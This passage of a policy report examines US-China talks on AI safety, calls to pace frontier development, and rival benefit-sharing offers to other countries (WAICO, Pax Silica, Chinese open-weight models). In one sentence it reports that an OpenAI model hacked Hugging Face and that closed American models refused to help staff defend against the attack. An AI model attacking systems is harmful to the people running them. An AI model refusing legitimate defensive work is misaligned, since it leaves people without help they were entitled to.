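The military talks continued despite the chip rule and a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after admitting a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, whose company American authorities accuse of helping to divert restricted chips to China. Trump and Bessent both said they did not raise the matter with the Chinese. The two governments may have learned to keep AI safety separate from their other disputes, or the talks may require so little of either side that neither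 has a reason to walk out.

### Requests to slow down

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked for much more when they spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23, the day before Trump and Xi held talks in Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

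Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, which Amodei put last. They probably chose it because neither has to let the other verify anything. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be harder to agree on, because officials would soon have to decide which models were dangerous enough to need safeguards and whether anyone could still release them for free download.

Other speakers at the Security Council were suspicious of the companies' plans. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to other countries. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the company an OpenAI model hacked this year. He said closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off the attack, so they used an open Chinese one. Roytburg also points out that the extensive testing the two chief executives favor is easiest for rich companies like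 theirs.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a related request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was modest because a government could help build the tools without promising to use them.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed American laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. MIRI's 2025 treaty proposal estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. If that is still roughly right, a single wait would use up a third to half of the American lead. The lead might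 shrink more slowly because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones, but if the waits were repeated, China would eventually have to slow down too for the lead to last.

Trump has refused to slow AI development. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks before the September summit, he asked American AI companies not to slow down so that they would stay ahead of China. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar contrast between the two leaders at APEC. Afterward, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but not if they would "destroy trillions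 of dollars of value".

Xi has been less blunt. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's foreign ministry reports that he told Trump the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and should not "guard against each other". This sounds warmer than anything Trump has said, but Xi has not publicly offered to limit China's own AI development. He also had a practical reason to want the United States to be less guarded, since looser chip controls were among his main requests that week.

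In the commentary *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, a director at a Chinese state think tank, describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither country will pause alone, and the louder the calls to slow down, the faster everyone goes. Li then raises the possibility of China and the United States jointly controlling the pace of development. Someone in Li's position would probably not have published this if the idea were unacceptable in Beijing, though a scholar's article is not an offer. American officials could ask about it privately with little risk.

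### Do small agreements grow?

Many people who follow these talks hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) gives the practical case for starting early. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level and military contacts agreed in September could make stability less dependent on the two presidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Li would begin with research exchanges, common standards and help for other countries, and would also have the two governments define which dangerous conduct is off limits.

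Some evidence supports this view. The 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons, while the Shenzhen understanding covers all major military actions. The two presidents have met three times this year, and their militaries have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. If officials start comparing their tests of advanced models, they will also be doing some of the technical work that a limit on those models would require.

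The less hopeful explanation is that these agreements succeeded because they required neither side to give anything up. Each government can decide for itself which incidents are worth reporting and which military actions are major. Neither got what it most wanted from the other. Xi wanted looser chip controls but got tighter ones, and Washington wanted China to stop copying American models but has announced no Chinese promise to do so.

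So far the record fits this explanation better. If the agreements were building toward a limit on AI, at least one country should by now have given something up, such as a chip sale, a secret or time. The promises have not steadily grown stronger either, because the Geneva talks lapsed and only Washington has described the newest promise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow talks, and that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, a sudden Chinese advance could end even the talks.

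The Cold War offers some support to both sides. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments the year before and may have produced both agreements. They did not sign a limit on their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after the hotline agreement, and Washington and Beijing will not have that long if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

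An agreement that requires neither side to give anything up can still be win-win. If the incident channel keeps one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, both will be far better off, even if the channel never leads to anything else. But a government may hesitate to use it, because the first American or Chinese official to call will probably have to admit to a rival that a company at home has lost control of its AI, and the rival could use that admission against the caller's country.

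A trade dispute may test the channel sooner. In September the negotiators extended their trade truce by only two months beyond November 10. If it expires in January without another extension, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

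## What happens when AI powers offer to share benefits with other countries?

The United States and China have promised each other very little on AI, but both have made offers to other countries. A broad agreement would need those countries because some host data centers, some are essential to the chip supply chain, and others could eventually train dangerous models themselves. Planners usually propose to win them over with *benefit sharing*, which means deliberately giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or a share of the profits.

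An AI power can share the resources used to build AI, the finished systems, or the money those systems earn, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Resources, access and money

| What the giver shares | Main cost to the giver | How easily the giver can withdraw it | Main risk |
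|---|---|---|---|
| Time on its own chips | Chips that its companies want | At once | Someone trains a dangerous model |
| The chips themselves, or training methods | Part of its lead | Hardly at all | The same, and a new competitor |
| Use of a model over the internet | Running costs | At once | Dependence |
| A model anyone can download | Lost sales | Never, once people have copies | Misuse by anyone |
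| Profits | Money that shareholders or voters want | Before each payment | The money never comes |

A government that shares resources helps other countries build AI of their own. Several countries could pool their chips and grant time on them, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN. Whoever runs the shared data center can check that nobody is training a large model and can cut off a user at any time. A government that ships the chips abroad loses that control, unless engineers have built it into the hardware.

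Sharing chips with other countries is expensive because the leading AI companies want the same chips. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving chips elsewhere could slow frontier progress and delay its benefits for everyone, though people who want a slower race would welcome slower progress. Chips are also of little use without engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had reportedly stayed there. Limited internet access is another obstacle, since only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

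Letting people use a finished model is cheaper, but the price can still be more than they can afford. In early 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, more than a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could lend foreign buyers the money instead. The Export-Import Bank of the United States has done this for AI on a tiny scale, approving nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

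When an AI power shares a model over the internet, the company running it can cut off access in seconds. This protects the country sharing the model, but a country that ran its hospitals and tax office on it would struggle to refuse demands from the model's home government. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the receiving country can keep its copy whatever happens, but terrorists can also download and keep the model.

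Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a country with no use for chips can spend it on roads. Companies could pledge part of any enormous profits they make, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. Such promises have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a nonprofit, but later planned to abandon the cap to attract more investment.

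An AI power that wants to enforce conditions on the benefits it shares will prefer ones it can later cut off, but a recipient that wants independence would rather have benefits it can keep. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem with India, because they could cut off fuel but could not take back the reactor.

### Benefits in return for safety

In the strategic version of benefit sharing, countries get the benefits only if they join a safety agreement. Dennis and colleagues describe a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would develop AI safely and keep the riskiest models away from nonmembers. A country that adopted the rules would get models, computing time or money, and would lose them if it broke the rules.

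Suppose a country loses 3 units of value by following the coalition's rules, through inspections and AI projects it has to drop. The coalition offers benefits worth 8, and the country thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the coalition will deliver them. Joining is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 3 = 3, so the deal is win-win. Now suppose a rival power offers benefits worth 4 with no conditions, and the country can accept only one offer. The country could then get 4 by turning the coalition down, so the coalition would have to offer more than about 9.3 to compete. Free models also weaken the coalition's position. If the country could get 3 of the original 8 by downloading a model, the coalition would be adding only 5, and joining would be worth 0.75.

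A leading country could also persuade a competitor to stay out of the race by offering benefits that make losing less frightening. Sharing technology can backfire, though. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap and tempts a lagging country to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Receiving countries' objections are mostly about power. A leading country could impose new export controls and then offer to relax them in return for obedience, so other countries would have to make concessions for what they used to get through ordinary trade. It could also require them to use only its cloud companies, or forbid them to build competing models. Even a condition sincerely meant for safety, such as a monitoring device on every donated chip, would let foreigners control how a country used its own equipment.

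Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that earlier benefit-sharing schemes rarely reduced global inequality. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but usually received no share of the resulting products. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most poor countries have gained little from it. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that sharing AI will become another contest for influence between the United States and China, as foreign aid has.

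Lesotho can't build superintelligence, so an AI power would gain almost nothing today from its promise not to. The promises worth paying for come from countries that could train frontier models or host someone else's. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates among those pursuing frontier AI. A government that cared only about safety would therefore spend its money on fairly rich countries. Poor countries would get an offer mainly if the government wanted something else from them. This would change if better algorithms let many more countries build dangerous systems, but by then it might be too late to start negotiating.

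### China's organization and its free models

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had signed by the end of July. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) now puts the total at 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the founders, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

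SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) and repeats a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population. Their populations add up to about 40 percent of the world total, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Any country can join the organization, and the founding agreement sets no membership criteria. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that members pay annual dues on a sliding scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and can leave with a year's notice. The organization will match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, support training and open-source software, and try to align members' rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. Reducing AI's risks is one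 of the organization's stated purposes, but the agreement as Magliveras describes it doesn't require members to limit or test anything.

The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. China ratified it first, and Russia's acceptance came into force on November 26, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026). It is unclear whether a third country has ratified it, though the organization has already held a summit in Beijing.

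Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 signatories ratified, 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision, so the rules would let the other members outvote China. But they may rarely want to, since China is the host and by far the strongest supplier.

Xi Jinping announced the actual benefits the day after the signing. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) lists 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years, AI centers with six regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He offered these to developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to get them. The weather system could save many lives, but the training is modest. Spread over a hundred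 countries, it comes to ten places per country per year.

China's more valuable offer is its free open-weight models. The best are only some months behind the strongest American systems, and users owe little beyond following the license. But running them can be expensive. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). At one byte per parameter, a user would need 35 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold it in memory. Those chips would cost about $1.1 million at 2025 prices, which a government or large university could afford but a village clinic could not.

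Beijing can't take back the open models it has already released, but it can stop releasing better ones. Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that while Xi was praising open-source AI as a "historic opportunity", his government was weighing restrictions on foreigners' access to some leading Chinese models. A country that built its public services on today's free model could find in two years that it has to pay for the next version or can't get it at all.

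On safety, Xi urged countries to keep AI under human control and to set up early warning and emergency systems, but a country that ignored this advice would lose nothing. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports that in the same speech he called for "openness and win-win cooperation" and asked others to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an apparent reference to American export controls. Xi wants countries to support China's view of who should be allowed to buy chips, and common technical standards could bring Chinese companies customers for years. SESEC compares the arrangement to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's.

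### Pax Silica and American exports

The American offer includes fewer countries and demands more of them. In December 2025, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI. In November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026).

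The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on, and to resist economic coercion. In return, they get a more secure place in a US-led supply chain. VOA mentions no guaranteed chip supply or common fund, so the material benefits probably come through separate deals with the US government and American companies.

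American officials say that Pax Silica is meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position as leverage, and isn't meant to isolate anyone. Many developing countries could describe their reliance on American chips the same way. Mao Ning, a Chinese spokesperson, responded to the declaration by saying that China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

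The American AI Exports Program is closer to benefit sharing, though it is mainly a way to sell American AI. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. American companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The government selects some of these packages and supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Buyers have to follow American export controls. The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so the United States benefits from each sale even if the buyer does nothing for safety.

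The United States has given another country easier access to AI chips in exchange for help in a war. It relaxed its limits on selling the chips to the United Arab Emirates following Emirati support in the Iran conflict, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in July.

The Biden administration came closer to the strategic version in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have tied exports of advanced chips and model weights to security conditions. The conditions were mostly meant to prevent theft and diversion. Close allies faced far fewer limits than other countries, so even this rule rewarded alignment with the United States as well as good conduct. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

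### Summits and the United Nations

The global AI summits began in Britain in 2023 as meetings about safety. Dennis and colleagues credit them with bringing China into the safety discussions and getting safety promises from the leading companies. But they say that far more low- and middle-income countries would have to take part before the summits could settle how to share benefits.

Later summit hosts gave access to AI more attention. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. A year later India held the first summit in a developing country, where governments endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked there for a $3 billion global fund to help countries develop basic AI skills, data and computing power. Dennis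 and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for one frontier training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, at which price the whole fund would pay for about three runs.

The United Nations has mostly provided forums for discussion. The General Assembly passes a resolution on AI and development every year, and it has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras expects no binding rules from these efforts and sees no discussion of a treaty. That judgment is harsh for such new bodies, but a health ministry that needs computing power would get little from them at present.

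Still, the talks matter to countries that have no other way to join international discussions on AI. A UN advisory body looked at seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none.

### Safety or sides

| Offer | Who is in | What they receive | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Training, regional centers, help finding suppliers | Pay dues and discuss common standards |
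| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone with enough chips | The model, to keep | Follow the license |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | A more secure place in the American supply chain | Act against theft and smuggling, and protect infrastructure |
| American AI Exports Program | Buyers that Washington accepts | Chips, models and help with financing | Pay, and follow American export controls |
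| Summits and UN bodies | Almost every country | A voice and some small funds | Nothing binding |

None of these benefits depends on a promise to limit or test dangerous AI. The American offers come closest, because stopping chip smuggling would make it easier for inspectors to count chips under a later agreement. But Washington wants to keep the chips from China, and signatories of the San Francisco Declaration can train any model they like.

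The two memberships look like opposing sides, since none of the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list signed the San Francisco Declaration. Wealth explains some of this split, because Washington mostly invited countries with money, chip factories or energy to offer. But India, which is poorer than Malaysia, signed the American declaration, while Malaysia joined WAICO.

Competition between the United States and China probably discourages both from attaching more safety conditions to their offers. If Washington offered Indonesia chips only if it accepted inspections of its data centers, Beijing could offer its models without inspections. Whichever country set a condition first would lose influence to the other. They could avoid this by setting the same condition together, as Washington and Moscow did when they wrote the nuclear non-proliferation rules, but that would take more agreement than Washington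 and Beijing have reached so far.

### What the receiving countries want

Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, gave the bluntest statement of the receiving countries' fears at the UN Security Council in September. It said that rules made for safety should never turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favor a few top models over open ones. Pakistan also took the danger seriously, and its foreign minister called human judgment and control over AI the top priority. But it objected to other countries deciding who is safe enough to have the technology. MIRI's proposed halt, which would deny AI chips to countries that refuse to sign, resembles what Pakistan warned about.

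Iran has more reason than most countries to welcome China's offer, since it can expect nothing from Washington. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, one Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and another proposed that the organization set up an AI ethics department. These requests could easily conflict, since an ethics department might recommend withholding some models from some members.

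Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese state media had good reason to print these remarks, and we can learn little from them about what Kazakhstan hopes to gain. Chinese commentators go further than most WAICO members have in public. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who accuses the United States of seeking global AI rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

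Some countries are taking help from both sides. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have planned a $1 billion package of digital projects there, including a laboratory in Nairobi for local AI developers. Kenya benefits from having two suppliers because it can compare offers and depend less on either one. But this also makes safety conditions harder to enforce, because a country that loses one supplier's help for breaking a rule can turn to the other.

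Wiaterek and Snoeij hoped that India might bargain on behalf of poorer countries. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, so American companies have much to lose there. It has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, but seems to have secured any benefits it got in return only for itself. Smaller countries would have to bargain together to have comparable influence, and WAICO might let them do this if its members ever voted against the host country.

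If Washington and Beijing started attaching safety conditions to their offers, governments like Pakistan's would probably ask whether the two powers followed the same rules. So far, neither has agreed to limit its own training runs or let foreigners inspect its data centers. Argentina's diplomats made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the nuclear powers had at least promised to work toward disarmament.
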